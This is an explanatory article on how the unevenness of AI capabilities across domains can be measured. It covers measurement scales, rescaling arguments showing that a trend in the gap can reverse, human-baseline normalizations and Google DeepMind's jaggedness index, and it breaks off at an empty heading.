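# Measuring the spread between AI capability domains: statistics, normalizations and what they show since 2020

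## What it means for AI capabilities to be spread out across domains

General-purpose AI systems, such as the language models behind chatbots, do some kinds of work far better than others. In 2025 Gemini Deep Think, a Google DeepMind system, scored 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. On ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, the best model gave the right time in 50.1% of cases, compared with 90.1% for people. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, cites the two results together as a case of "jagged intelligence". This use of "jagged" goes back to 2023, when Ethan Mollick and his co-authors wrote of a "jagged frontier". As he recalls in *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing), they meant that AI did some work very well and other work very badly, in a pattern that did not match people's sense of which work was hard.

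A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks solved. A *domain* is a kind of task, such as mathematics, coding or computer use, measured by one or more benchmarks. The *frontier score* on a benchmark is the best score any AI system has reached by a given date. On OSWorld, a benchmark of real computer tasks across several operating systems, the frontier score rose from roughly 12% to 66.3% by early 2026, according to Stanford HAI. A *capability profile* lists the standing in each domain at one date, either for a single system or for the frontier as a whole, and the *spread* is how far apart those standings are. The frontier's profile can be more even than that of any single system. If one model scores 80% in mathematics and 40% in coding while another scores 40% and 80%, the frontier score is 80% in both domains, although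 neither model reaches 80% in both.

People who want to automate work care about the spread because a job made up of many tasks moves at the speed of the task AI does worst. Mollick describes a team that used GPT-4.1 to reproduce an issue of the Cochrane reviews, which are systematic surveys of medical evidence. The team did about 12 work-years of labour in two days, but a person still had to handle the cases that required opening supplementary files or emailing authors for unpublished data, which the model could not do. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that ordinary users can find a model hard to use productively, even if it is very good on average, when its reliability varies and they cannot tell where it drops. Forecasters need to know which domains will catch up and when, but experts disagree about this, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*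 (2026).

Mollick discusses the writer Tomas Pueyo's argument that the spread will not matter for long. Pueyo reasons that human ability is mostly fixed and AI ability is growing fast, so even an AI that is relatively bad at running a vending machine will end up better at it than any person. Mollick answers that general progress may not fix some weaknesses, and his main example is that language models do not permanently learn from new tasks. They disagree about whether AI will pass the human level in its weakest domains, which could happen even if the spread never shrinks.

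### Three questions that get confused

Claims that AI capabilities are "converging" often concern something other than the spread between domains. For example, the AI Index section "Model Performance Converges at the Frontier" draws its evidence from Arena, a leaderboard that rates models by human votes. In March 2026 the top models of four companies were within 25 rating points of each other, compared with roughly 97 points in the previous year's edition. These figures measure the spread between models on one test, which is compatible with any spread between domains, since four nearly equal models could all be excellent at mathematics and poor at reading clocks. *AI Cartography* (2026) gives a short proof that two systems can have the same total score but different abilities, using systems that swap strengths across dimensions.

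A high correlation between domains across models means that models that do well in one domain also tend to do well in the others, but it doesn't show whether capability profiles are becoming more or less uneven. Suppose three successive models score 40%, 60% and 80% in mathematics, and 10%, 20% and 30% in coding. The correlation is perfect, yet the gap between the domains grows from 30 points to 50. If the coding scores are 10%, 35% and 60% instead, the correlation is still perfect, but the gap shrinks from 30 points to 20.

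*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) rated several AI systems on eight cognitive dimensions and found that their profiles had broadly the same shape at different overall levels. Semantic memory and language were among the strong dimensions for nearly all the systems, and object permanence (knowing that things continue to exist out of sight) was among the weak ones. A system can therefore be better than another on every dimension and still be uneven. Some of the correlation between capabilities comes from the passage of time, because newer models are better at most things. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a single statistical factor explains 90% of the variation in models' benchmark scores, and 77% after the linear time trend is removed.

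"Jaggedness" has several meanings, and only one of them, unevenness across tasks, is a spread between domains. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists that use alongside others, in which the word describes larger models that do worse than smaller ones, accuracy that declines with more reasoning steps, and performance that collapses as problems get harder.

### No exchange rate between points

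Measuring the gap between two domains, such as mathematics and coding, means subtracting one score from the other or dividing one by the other, which presupposes a common unit. There is no agreed way to convert a point on a mathematics benchmark into a point on a coding benchmark, so writers on AI call the scores *incommensurable*. This is looser than the word's meaning in Euclid's geometry, where, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains, two magnitudes are incommensurable when no unit fits a whole number of times into both.

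The gap between a system's scores in two domains depends on which tasks the benchmarks include. Suppose a coding benchmark has 100 tasks and a system solves 50 of them. If the benchmark's makers add 100 easy tasks and the system solves them all, its score rises to 75%. The system hasn't changed, but its coding score has risen by 25 points relative to its mathematics score. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) notes that even a plain average across benchmarks assumes, first, that the performances are commensurate, meaning that they can be measured on a common scale.

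People can set exchange rates between domains by convention. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, give the example of horsepower, which James Watt used to put a mill and other machines on one scale of power. They propose a similar scale for AI, based on the share of the world's population that would succeed at a task. Several such conventions are currently in use, with no agreement on which to use.

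### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

How much arithmetic a set of numbers can bear depends on the kind of scale they come from. The usual classification is that of S. S. Stevens, who directed the Psycho-Acoustic Laboratory at Harvard. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) he sorted scales by the conversions that leave their information intact. (His simplest type, the nominal scale, covers mere labels such as the numbers on football shirts.)

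On an *ordinal* scale, only the order is meaningful. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1, the softest, to 10, the hardest, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. Any *monotone rescaling*, which keeps the order but may change the distances between values, gives an equally good hardness scale. On an *interval* scale, equal differences mean equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. In Celsius, for example, the rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals the rise from 20 to 30, though 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A *ratio* scale also has a true zero, as length and weight do, so "twice as long" means the same in inches and centimetres.

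*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) gives an example from AI for each type of scale. Leaderboard rank is ordinal, and training time and energy use are on ratio scales. The interval example is a hypothetical ability score from item response theory, a statistical model that estimates test-takers' ability and the difficulty of the questions together. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports the objection that any monotone rescaling of such scores produces an equally valid model, which would make them ordinal rather than interval.

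The percentage of tasks solved has a true zero when read as a count of tasks, and 50% is twice as many tasks as 25%. As a measure of mathematical *ability*, though, it is hard to treat as more than ordinal, since the tasks between 90% and 95% may be much harder than those between 10% and 15%. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, point out that percentages do not fit any of Stevens's types, because they are bounded at both ends.

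### Range, standard deviation and coefficient of variation

Three simple statistics describe the spread of a profile with $n$ domain scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and mean $\bar{x}$. The *range* is the highest score minus the lowest:

$$R = x_{\max} - x_{\min}$$

The *standard deviation* is the typical distance of the scores from their mean. One squares each score's distance from the mean, averages the squares and takes the square root:

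$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

With only two domains it is exactly half the range. The *coefficient of variation* expresses the standard deviation as a fraction of the mean:

$$CV = \frac{\sigma}{\bar{x}}$$

Stevens held that the standard deviation needs at least an interval scale and the coefficient of variation a ratio scale. For example, two cities at 10 and 20 degrees Celsius have a standard deviation of 5 degrees and a coefficient of variation of 0.33. In Fahrenheit the same cities are at 50 and 68 degrees. The standard deviation is then 9 degrees, which is the same spread in smaller units, but the coefficient of variation falls to 0.15 because the two scales have different zero points. The principle is to use only statistics that do not change when one legitimate scale replaces another. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) illustrates it with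 inches and centimetres.

Many statisticians reject the rule that the type of measurement scale determines which statistics may be computed. Velleman and Wilkinson argue that statistics forbidden by the rule have often given useful results, and that the right analysis depends on the question. Stevens himself thought banning standard deviations for ordinal data would do little good, but he insisted that they are in error to the extent that the steps of the scale are unequal. These positions are compatible for AI benchmarks. Anyone may compute the standard deviation of percentage scores, but a trend that appears on one reasonable scale and vanishes on another is not yet a finding about capabilities.

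### Two domains, two answers

Suppose that between two dates the frontier score in domain A rises from 60% to 95%, and in domain B from 10% to 50%.

| | Earlier date | Later date | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates, A and B | 60% and 10% | 95% and 50% | |
| Range (gap in points) | 50 | 45 | narrower |
| Standard deviation (points) | 25 | 22.5 | narrower |
| Coefficient of variation of success rates | 0.71 | 0.31 | narrower |
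| Error rates, A and B | 40% and 90% | 5% and 50% | |
| B's error rate as a multiple of A's | 2.25 | 10 | wider |
| Coefficient of variation of error rates | 0.38 | 0.82 | wider |

The gap between A and B has fallen from 50 points to 45, but B's error rate has gone from 2.25 times A's to 10 times A's. For the same test results, the coefficient of variation falls when calculated from tasks solved and rises when calculated from tasks failed. Both calculations are valid, because a percentage score can be measured up from 0% or down from 100%.

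The two descriptions suit different purposes. Someone who has to correct the failures on 100 tasks of each kind makes 50 more corrections in B than in A at the earlier date and 45 more at the later one, so for that person the gap has narrowed slightly. For someone deciding how much more carefully to check B's output than A's, the error ratio is more useful, and it has more than quadrupled. The percentages cannot show whether the ability behind B has moved closer to the ability behind A, because a monotone rescaling of the scores can turn a narrowing gap into a widening one.

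### The four choices behind a claim about spread

Any claim that AI is becoming more or less uneven depends on the choice of domains, the method of converting their scores to a common scale (the *normalization*), whose performance serves as the reference, and the choice of statistic. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, states all four choices unusually openly.

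Domains can be defined as cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as writing and coding, or the tasks for which people actually use AI. Theories of human cognition supply some ten to twenty broad categories, while ESCO, the European catalogue of occupational skills, has about 14,000 entries. The choice of domains can reverse the trend in the spread. In the invented case, the range falls from 50 to 45 points, but adding a domain C that stays at 10% throughout makes it rise from 50 to 85.

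Normalization can change the size of a gap. The AI Index reports scores as a percentage of a human baseline. People score about 72% on OSWorld, so the frontier score of 66.3% becomes roughly 92% of the human level. The same conversion turns the 50.1% score on ClockBench into about 56%. The gap between the two benchmarks is 16 points in raw scores and 36 points on the human scale.

That conversion depends on which people are the reference group. Morris and colleagues discuss a representative sample of adults and a sample of experts. Suppose a system scores 60% on both chemistry questions and clock reading, that adults average 30% on the chemistry and chemists 70%, and that both groups read clocks correctly 90% of the time. Compared with adults, the system is 30 points ahead in chemistry and 30 behind in clock reading, a gap of 60. Compared with chemists, it is 10 and 30 points behind, a gap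 of 20. Romero and colleagues add that the people in human baselines are often those who were easy to recruit, such as graduate students and crowd workers.

The choice of statistic can also change the result. The range depends only on the best and worst domains, so one odd benchmark can largely determine it. The standard deviation uses the scores from every domain, and Morris and colleagues use it for their jaggedness index. Including domain C in the invented case raises the standard deviation from 23.6 to 34.7 points, and the range also rises. The coefficient of variation, however, falls from 0.88 to 0.67 because the average score almost doubles.

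## Why rescaling scores can reverse the direction of a gap

In the invented case, the frontier score rises from 60% to 95% in domain A and from 10% to 50% in domain B. The gap, measured as a ratio, narrows when we count tasks solved and widens when we count tasks failed. Researchers routinely apply several other changes of scale to success rates, and these also give conflicting results on whether B is catching up.

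### Seven measures of one change

The logarithm of the success rate treats equal ratios as equal steps, so a rise from 10% to 20% counts as much as a rise from 40% to 80%. The logarithm of the error rate does the same for failures, so cutting errors from 40% to 20% counts as much as cutting them from 4% to 2%. The *log-odds*, or logit, is the logarithm of the ratio of the success rate to the error rate. The *probit* of a success rate $p$, written as a fraction, is the point on a bell curve below which a fraction $p$ of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the mean. On both the log-odds and probit scales, 50% becomes zero, and a one-point change near 0% or 100% counts for more than one near 50%.

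| Measure of spread | Conversion of each score | Earlier date | Later date | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in percentage points | $100p$ | 50 | 45 | narrower |
| Gap in log success rate | $\ln p$ | 1.79 | 0.64 | narrower |
| Gap in log-odds | $\ln \frac{p}{1-p}$ | 2.60 | 2.94 | wider |
| Gap in probits | $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ | 1.53 | 1.64 | wider |
| Gap in log error rate | $-\ln(1-p)$ | 0.81 | 2.30 | wider |
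| Coefficient of variation of success rates | $p$ | 0.71 | 0.31 | narrower |
| Coefficient of variation of error rates | $1-p$ | 0.38 | 0.82 | wider |

The log-odds gap is the sum of the gap in log success and the gap in log error, which is 1.79 + 0.81 = 2.60 at the earlier date and 0.64 + 2.30 = 2.94 at the later one. Log-odds therefore treat successes and failures symmetrically, which is a reason to prefer them to either logarithm alone. But probits are also symmetric, and the gap can move in opposite directions on the two scales. If one domain goes from 80% to 99% while another goes from 20% to 80%, the gap widens from 2.77 to 3.21 in log-odds but narrows from 1.68 to 1.48 in probits.

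The gap measures in the table differ only in how much weight they give to points in different parts of the scale. In raw points, A gains 35 (from 60 to 95) and B gains 40 (from 10 to 50), so the gap narrows. If a point in A's range counts for more than 40/35 of a point in B's range, about 14% extra, then A has gained more and the gap has widened. A scale that counts every point above 55% as exactly 40/35 of a point makes the gap 50.7 at both dates. Statisticians call a difference that depends on a second factor, as this gap depends on the date, an *interaction*, and they call it removable if a rescaling can make it vanish.

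Which score gains matter most depends on what the system is used for. Gregory Lewis, a contractor with the research organisation Forethought, gives two examples in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026). For an autopilot, only the last fractions of a percent may matter, with anything less equally useless. For scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero may be transformative, and a higher rate is a bonus. Someone who wants an autopilot would therefore see A pulling away from B, while someone who wants breakthroughs would say B had nearly caught up, because it had gone from rare to frequent success.

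### When a rescaling can reverse the direction

The reversal can occur with scores other than those chosen for A and B, and with any number of domains. If every domain's score rises between two dates, and at least two domains have different scores at each date, then some increasing rescaling, applied to all the domains alike, narrows the spread and another widens it.

For the proof, call the lowest and highest scores at the earlier date $m$ and $M$, and those at the later date $m'$ and $M'$. Since every score rises, $m < m'$ and $M < M'$. To make the spread narrow, pick a point $c$ between the old minimum $m$ and the new minimum $m'$, and flatten the scale above it:

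$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \le c \\ c + \varepsilon (x - c) & \text{if } x > c \end{cases}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number, so $f$ still preserves the order of scores. All the later scores lie above $c$, so $f$ shrinks their range to $\varepsilon (M' - m')$. The earlier range stays at or above $\min(M, c) - m$, because the lowest earlier score lies below $c$ and keeps its value. A small enough $\varepsilon$ therefore makes the later range smaller than the earlier one.

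To make the spread widen, pick a point $d$ between the old maximum $M$ and the new maximum $M'$, and flatten the scale below it:

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} d - \varepsilon (d - x) & \text{if } x \le d \\ x & \text{if } x > d \end{cases}$$

All the earlier scores lie in the flattened part, so their range is $\varepsilon (M - m)$. The later range is at least $M' - \max(m', d)$, which is positive however small $\varepsilon$ becomes. The same proof works for the standard deviation, because the standard deviation of $n$ scores lies between $1/\sqrt{2n}$ times their range and half their range.

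For A and B, the lower score rises from 10% to 50% and the higher score from 60% to 95%. If we flatten the scale above 30% by multiplying differences there by $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the earlier scores become 33 and 10 and the later ones 36.5 and 32, so the gap falls from 23 to 4.5. If we instead flatten it below 80% by the same factor, the earlier scores become 78 and 73 and the later ones 95 and 77, so the gap grows from 5 to 18. Both scales rank scores in the same order as the raw percentages.

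Some gaps change in the same direction on any increasing scale, provided every domain is converted the same way. If A stays at 60% while B rises from 10% to 50%, the gap narrows, because B's converted score moves towards A's. If the lower score stays fixed while the higher one rises, the gap widens. The range across several domains therefore also widens if domain C stays lowest at 10% while the highest score rises.

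A frontier score records the best result to date, so it cannot fall. Rescaling can therefore turn a widening range into a narrowing one, or the reverse, unless the lowest or highest score stays the same. The highest score stays the same once it reaches 100%, and any rise in the lowest score then narrows the gap in points. But a perfect score, as Lewis notes, does not imply total mastery. The system's ability in the leading domain may keep growing after the benchmark can no longer measure it.

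Even when the top score is fixed, rescaling can reverse the direction of change in the standard deviation if there are three or more domains, because the middle scores can move too. Suppose three domains go from 90%, 50% and 10% to 90%, 80% and 11%. The range shrinks on every scale; in points, it falls from 80 to 79. But the standard deviation in points rises from 32.7 to 35.1, because the middle score has moved further from the lowest.

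All of this assumes the same rescaling for every domain, but there is no agreed way to convert points on one benchmark into points on another. If the makers of B's benchmark tripled its length by adding easy tasks that every system solves, B's frontier score would become 70% at the earlier date and 83% at the later one. Systems would rank the same on the benchmark, but B would lead A by 10 points at the earlier date and trail it by 12 at the later one. If each domain can be rescaled separately, the scores show only that each domain improved, not which one leads. An unchanged score for the leader or laggard would also no longer rule out a reversal in the gap's direction.

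### The argument from ordinal scores

Those results feed an argument that benchmark scores cannot settle whether capabilities are converging:

1. Benchmark scores show which of two systems is more capable in a domain, but not by how much.
2. If so, any increasing rescaling of the scores describes capability equally well.
3. When every domain improves, some of these rescalings narrow the spread and others widen it.

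By the theorem above, different rescalings can give the spread different directions, so the scores alone do not determine its direction. Anyone who disputes this has to show either that scores carry more information than their order or that some rescalings are not valid.

Lewis argues that test scores give only a ranking, not the size of the differences. People care about abilities such as software engineering, and inferring one from a count of solved tasks takes two steps, from the score to what the test measures and from that to the ability. The ranking survives both steps as long as each link is loosely positive. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths. The size of a difference carries over only if both links are nearly exact, and it would be absurd to call the first pupil 50% better at maths. Sometimes the links are that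 tight, as when a person who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. Football ability has no such scale, although running speed is part of it.

The best candidate for a natural scale is log-odds, which have a literal meaning in games. In chess, two players' Elo ratings can be used to calculate the odds that either will win. Elo is based on the Bradley-Terry model, which measures strength on a scale with a true zero (a player who always loses) and true multiples (doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against anyone). The same arithmetic applies to a benchmark if each question is treated as an opponent. A system scoring 50% then has odds of 1 to 1, and one scoring 33% has odds of 1 to 2, so it is half as strong. The odds of success in A are 13.5 times those in B at the earlier date and 19 times at the later one, so the gap widens.

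This is a real ratio scale, but it measures success at answering those questions. Lewis argues that it works for games because being good at a game is nearly the same as winning it, whereas being good at coding is not the same as beating other systems on a coding test. A system that outscored a rival 99.9% of the time would have odds of about 1,000 to 1, but few people would call it a thousand times better at coding. Even in chess, he finds it strained to equate skill with winning. The best engines never lose to people, so their odds are in effect unlimited, largely because they do not make the clear mistakes that lose games.

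Log-loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text, also has a true zero. Lewis compares it with reaction time in people, which correlates weakly with intelligence, but someone who reacts twice as fast is not twice as clever. Log-loss is also hard to compare between domains because some kinds of text are inherently more predictable than others. The same log-loss on mathematics and on computer code need not reflect the same skill.

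Lewis considers money the strongest candidate for a scale because it measures something people already want to know. The price customers will pay for an upgraded model shows what the upgrade is worth, though it may not show how much more capable the model is. Measuring the spread in money would also give every domain the same unit, which no set of benchmarks does. But prices respond to much besides ability, including subsidies and markets in which the winner takes nearly everything. If buyers pay for unsupervised work only above 90% reliability, A's rise to 95% creates a market and B's rise to 50% does not, so the gap in value widens regardless of what happens to the gap in ability.

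Temperature is an encouraging precedent. Mercury and alcohol thermometers gave systematically different scales, but physicists arrived at a common one by refining theory and instruments together. Lewis accepts that something similar could happen for AI, but he is not optimistic, because AI has few fixed points like the freezing and boiling points of water to calibrate against, and because its measures differ in the whole shape of their curves, while the thermometers differed by small distortions. He extends the criticism to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the research institute Epoch AI's single score per model, whose intervals come from an assumed logistic curve, and to time horizons, which grow exponentially when the underlying test score grows steadily.

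### Whether only mild rescalings are plausible

The other way to resist the argument is to accept that no scale is natural but deny that every increasing rescaling is worth considering. The two rescalings in the proof make most of the scale a tenth as steep, and nobody has proposed them as measures of anything. Lewis concedes that some rescalings are less plausible than others, saying that AI capability is closer to linear in ECI than in ECI raised to the 250th power. He also reports that ECI correlates at about 0.97 across models with its own rank order, which discards the distances between models. A chart of progress looks much the same with either on the vertical axis.

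That concession matters less for the spread between domains than it seems to. Lewis points out that values and ranks will correlate tightly in any set of scores that is not oddly distributed. A change in the spread is a small difference between differences, and a high correlation between two scales over a wide range of scores is weak evidence that such a change will have the same direction on both. The four scores of A and B (10%, 50%, 60% and 95%) correlate at 0.995 with their log-odds, yet the gap between A and B narrows in percentages and widens in log-odds.

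Whether a mild rescaling can reverse the direction of a gap depends on how unequal the gains are. For A and B, upper points need to be worth only 14% more than lower ones, and hardly anyone could rule that out. Suppose instead that A goes from 90% to 95% while B goes from 10% to 50%. Upper points would then have to be worth eight times as much. This gap narrows in raw points, in log-odds (from 4.39 to 2.94) and in probits (from 2.56 to 1.64). It still widens on the log of the error rate, from 2.20 to 2.30, because A's error rate halved while B's fell by less than half. Reporting the break-even figure, which is the laggard's gain in points divided by the leader's, lets readers judge whether a reversal would take an unusual scale.

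Even without a full interval scale, people can sometimes know more than the order of scores. Lewis gives the example of democracy. Nobody can measure it in units, but the distance between the United States and North Korea is plainly greater than the distance between Iceland and the United States. Such a judgement would be enough for A and B, since the gap narrows exactly when B's advance is larger than A's. But these judgements fail for differences of similar size, and for cases that fall short in different ways, such as Singapore and Serbia. Advances in mathematics and computer use differ in kind, and people who compare them will often disagree about which was larger.

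So the argument holds in a weaker form than its premises suggest. Scores do not settle the direction of the gap whenever the leading and lagging domains have made comparable gains and no purpose gives a reason to prefer one scale. Lewis advises dropping the general question where possible and arguing about specific ones in their own units, such as security incidents or insurance premiums for cyber risk.

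### How education researchers met the same problem

The same problem arises when economists measure gaps between groups of pupils. *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (Bond and Lang, 2013) uses two American surveys of children's reading scores to examine how the gap between black and white pupils changes from the start of kindergarten to third grade under conversions that preserve the order of scores. In the survey of children of the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, plausible conversions reversed the growth of the gap. In the Early Childhood Longitudinal Study, they greatly reduced its growth in the early school years but did not reverse it. The effect of the choice of scale therefore depended on the data, as it does in the invented cases above.

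When the conversion only had to preserve the order of scores, the data allowed a much wider range of results. Bond and Lang later summarised the data as compatible both with a small gap in kindergarten that then declined and with no initial gap followed by growth. This demonstrates the reversal result in real data and shows how much their other findings depend on which conversions count as "plausible".

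Bond and Lang's *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7* ties test scores to an outcome by replacing each score in each grade with the average amount of schooling that pupils with that score eventually completed. The distance between two scores is then the difference in average schooling associated with them. On this scale, the gap between Black and white pupils still grew rapidly in the early years, particularly in reading. But measurement error in the tests made the method understate the gap, and after correction the gap was large and roughly constant. The trend therefore depended on the correction, even though the outcome had given the scale a meaning. An AI benchmark scaled by, say, the market value of work done at each score would need similar care over measurement error.

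Another remedy is to avoid units altogether. Ho and Haertel (2006), in *Metric-Free Measures of Test Score Trends and Gaps with Policy-Relevant Examples*, compare groups with graphs and statistics that no increasing rescaling of the test can change. One such statistic is the chance that a randomly chosen pupil from one group outscores a randomly chosen pupil from the other. Stretching the scale changes the distance between two pupils' scores but not which one is higher. Because these measures have no unit, Ho and Haertel could compare the gap between Hispanic and white pupils in California across four testing programmes over seven years. They also used the measures to compare trends in states' own high-stakes reading tests with trends in a national assessment between 2002 and 2003.

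The method does not carry over directly to AI. Two groups of pupils sit the same test, and each group has a whole distribution of scores, whereas a frontier profile has a single score on each of several different tests. A metric-free comparison needs a population that has taken all the tests, so that one can measure the share of it that the frontier beats in each domain. Rescaling the benchmarks does not change these shares, even if each domain is rescaled differently. But subtracting one share from another treats the step from the 50th to the 60th percentile as equal to the step from the 89th to the 99th, so the same theorem applies to differences between percentiles.

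### The coefficient of variation of error rates

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* instead uses one scale, error rates, and suggests reporting their coefficient of variation across domains. The reason is that a benchmark suite often counts each domain once, but users meet weak areas in proportion to how much of their work falls there. The paper illustrates this with a bridge that has equal numbers of safe 2-metre spans and sagging 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres long, but a person walking across covers 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres.

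In general, the experienced average is $1 + CV^2$ times the plain one, where $CV$ is the coefficient of variation of the span lengths. For the bridge, $CV$ is 0.6 and the factor is 1.36. In the model, spans represent the stretches between tasks that an AI system knows how to do, and the system's expected error within a stretch is proportional to the stretch's length. If the known tasks lie at random along the line, the lengths follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so $CV$ is 1 and the experienced error is twice the plain average. A more capable system has more densely packed known tasks and shorter stretches on average, but the mean and standard deviation shrink together, so $CV$ stays at 1. Within this model, AI improves everywhere and the absolute spread of its errors falls, but its relative unevenness stays the same.

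For real systems, the paper's preferred method is to weight each domain by how often users need it. When no such weights exist, it offers the coefficient of variation, which it calls a diagnostic and "not a structural estimator without additional assumptions". A high value is a warning that the plain average may overstate the system's performance, if the domains with high error rates also make up much of users' work.

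The coefficient of variation of error rates is a suitable measure of trend for people who think of progress as cutting errors by a constant proportion. If the error rates in A and B both halve, from 40% and 90% to 20% and 45%, it stays at 0.38, while the gap in points halves and the coefficient of variation of success rates drops from 0.71 to 0.19. But the coefficient for error rates tends to rise as the best domains approach zero errors. When error rates fall from 10% and 20% to 1% and 11%, it rises from 0.33 to 0.83, though both domains have improved by 9 points. If one of two domains has no errors, the coefficient is exactly 1 whether the other's error rate is 50% or 1%, so it no longer shows how far the weaker domain lags.

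## Scores standardized against human performance

Researchers often use human scores to put several domains on one scale. If people have taken each benchmark, researchers can measure how far a system is above or below them in mathematics, clock reading and computer use, and compare those distances. The conversions range from a simple ratio to Google DeepMind's jaggedness index, which also accounts for how much people differ from one another.

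### Percentage of a human baseline

The AI Index uses the ratio. For each benchmark and year, Stanford HAI divides the best model's score $x$ by an established human score $h$:

$$r = 100 \times \frac{x}{h}$$

On the 2026 chart, frontier systems match or exceed the human baseline on older tests such as ImageNet (image recognition) and MMLU (exam questions from many subjects). They have reached or come close to it on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. They remain below it on OSWorld and on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering.

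A model that solves nothing scores zero on this scale, and each benchmark enters the chart at whatever ratio the best model had reached. The spread can therefore start out wide or narrow, but once models score perfectly, it depends only on the human scores. People score about 72% on OSWorld and 90.1% on ClockBench, so a perfect system would score 139% and 111% on this scale. Its scores would be 28 points apart even though it made no mistakes on either test, compared with 36 points for the actual frontier scores.

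Adding easy tasks to a benchmark still affects a system's score after it is divided by the human score. If a system scores 50% where people score 60%, its score is 83% of the human score. Doubling the number of tasks by adding ones that both the system and people always solve raises that to 94%.

### Charts that start every benchmark at the same value

A widely copied chart of AI progress avoids that problem but fixes the spread at the start. It first appeared in *Dynabench* (2021), a paper by Douwe Kiela and colleagues on replacing fixed benchmarks with ones that people keep updating. Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023), a blog post by Kiela and three co-authors, extended the chart to newer tests and gave the formula. With $X$ for an AI system's score, $H$ for the human score and $S$ for the best baseline score reported in the paper that introduced the benchmark, the position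 on the chart is

$$k = \frac{X - H}{|S - H|}$$

Every benchmark starts at −1 and reaches 0 at the human level. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* multiplies the values by 100, so the lines run from −100 to 0. It covers twelve benchmarks with results from 1998 to 2023 and labels each with a capability, such as handwriting recognition for the digit test MNIST and code generation for HumanEval.

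If all the benchmarks began on the same date, the spread in standardized scores on that date would be zero, whatever the raw scores. For example, if people score 90% on two invented benchmarks, P and Q, and the first AI systems tested score 20% on P and 80% on Q, both AI results would get the same standardized score despite being 60 percentage points apart.

| | Score on P | Score on Q | Position of P | Position of Q | Gap in points | Gap on the chart |
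|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI score | 20% | 80% | −1 | −1 | 60 | 0 |
| Halfway to people | 55% | 85% | −0.5 | −0.5 | 30 | 0 |
| Perfect score | 100% | 100% | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.86 |

Measured in points, the gap between P and Q closes completely. On the chart, it grows from 0 to 0.86, because one unit is 70 points for P and 10 points for Q. The gap on the chart could not have narrowed, because it started at zero.

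Real benchmarks begin in different years, and each new one starts at −1 however able the frontier system is. If five benchmarks are at the human level and researchers add a sixth, the standard deviation of the positions rises from 0 to 0.37. The size of a unit also depends on how much effort the benchmark's makers put into their first systems. If they had first tested a system that scored 80% on P instead of 20%, a later score of 85% would be at −0.5 instead of −0.07.

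The chart works well for its original purpose of showing how quickly AI goes from a first attempt to the human level. Contextual AI notes, for example, that systems saturated the language test GLUE within a year and its harder successor SuperGLUE even faster. Comparing these speeds does not require the starting positions to be meaningful.

### The jaggedness index step by step

The same distance from the human average can be large or small, depending on how much people's scores vary. Suppose a system scores 70% on two tests where people average 60%, so it scores 117% of the human average on both. If nearly everyone scores between 50% and 70% on the first test, the system is close to the best people. If people's scores on the second test range from 20% to 100%, it is only slightly above average.

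A *human z-score* takes this into account by dividing the distance from the human mean by the human standard deviation. The jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues builds on it in four steps. The first is to compute, for each domain $i$, the z-score of a model with score $x_i$, where people have mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Next, one clips the z-score at a limit $C$, for instance 3, so that anything above 3 becomes 3 and anything below −3 becomes −3. Statisticians call this Winsorization:

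$$z'_i = \max(-C, \min(C, z_i))$$

The index $J$ is the standard deviation of the $N$ clipped z-scores around their mean $\bar{z}'$:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z'_i - \bar{z}')^2}$$

$J$ lies between 0 and $C$. It is 0 for a model that is two standard deviations worse than people in every domain, and also for one that is two standard deviations better in every domain. The last step is to compute the change from one model generation to the next, $\Delta J_t = J_t - J_{t-1}$, which is negative when the profile has become smoother.

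Adding tasks that both people and the system always solve does not change the system's z-score. If people average 60% with a standard deviation of 20 points and a system scores 50%, its z-score is −0.5. Doubling the length of the test with such tasks raises the system's score to 75% and the human mean to 80%, and halves the human standard deviation to 10 points, so the z-score is still −0.5. Z-scores also correct for differences in difficulty between editions of a test, provided that similar people take each edition.

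Another reason Morris and colleagues give for using a human reference is that jaggedness is an "inherently anthropocentric concept". People call an AI system jagged when its strengths and weaknesses look strange next to their own, and most worries about safety and usability arise from those differences. No person is equally good at everything, so the reference is the average of a group. A model whose strengths and weaknesses match that group's is smooth by definition, even if its raw scores vary widely.

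### The Gemini example

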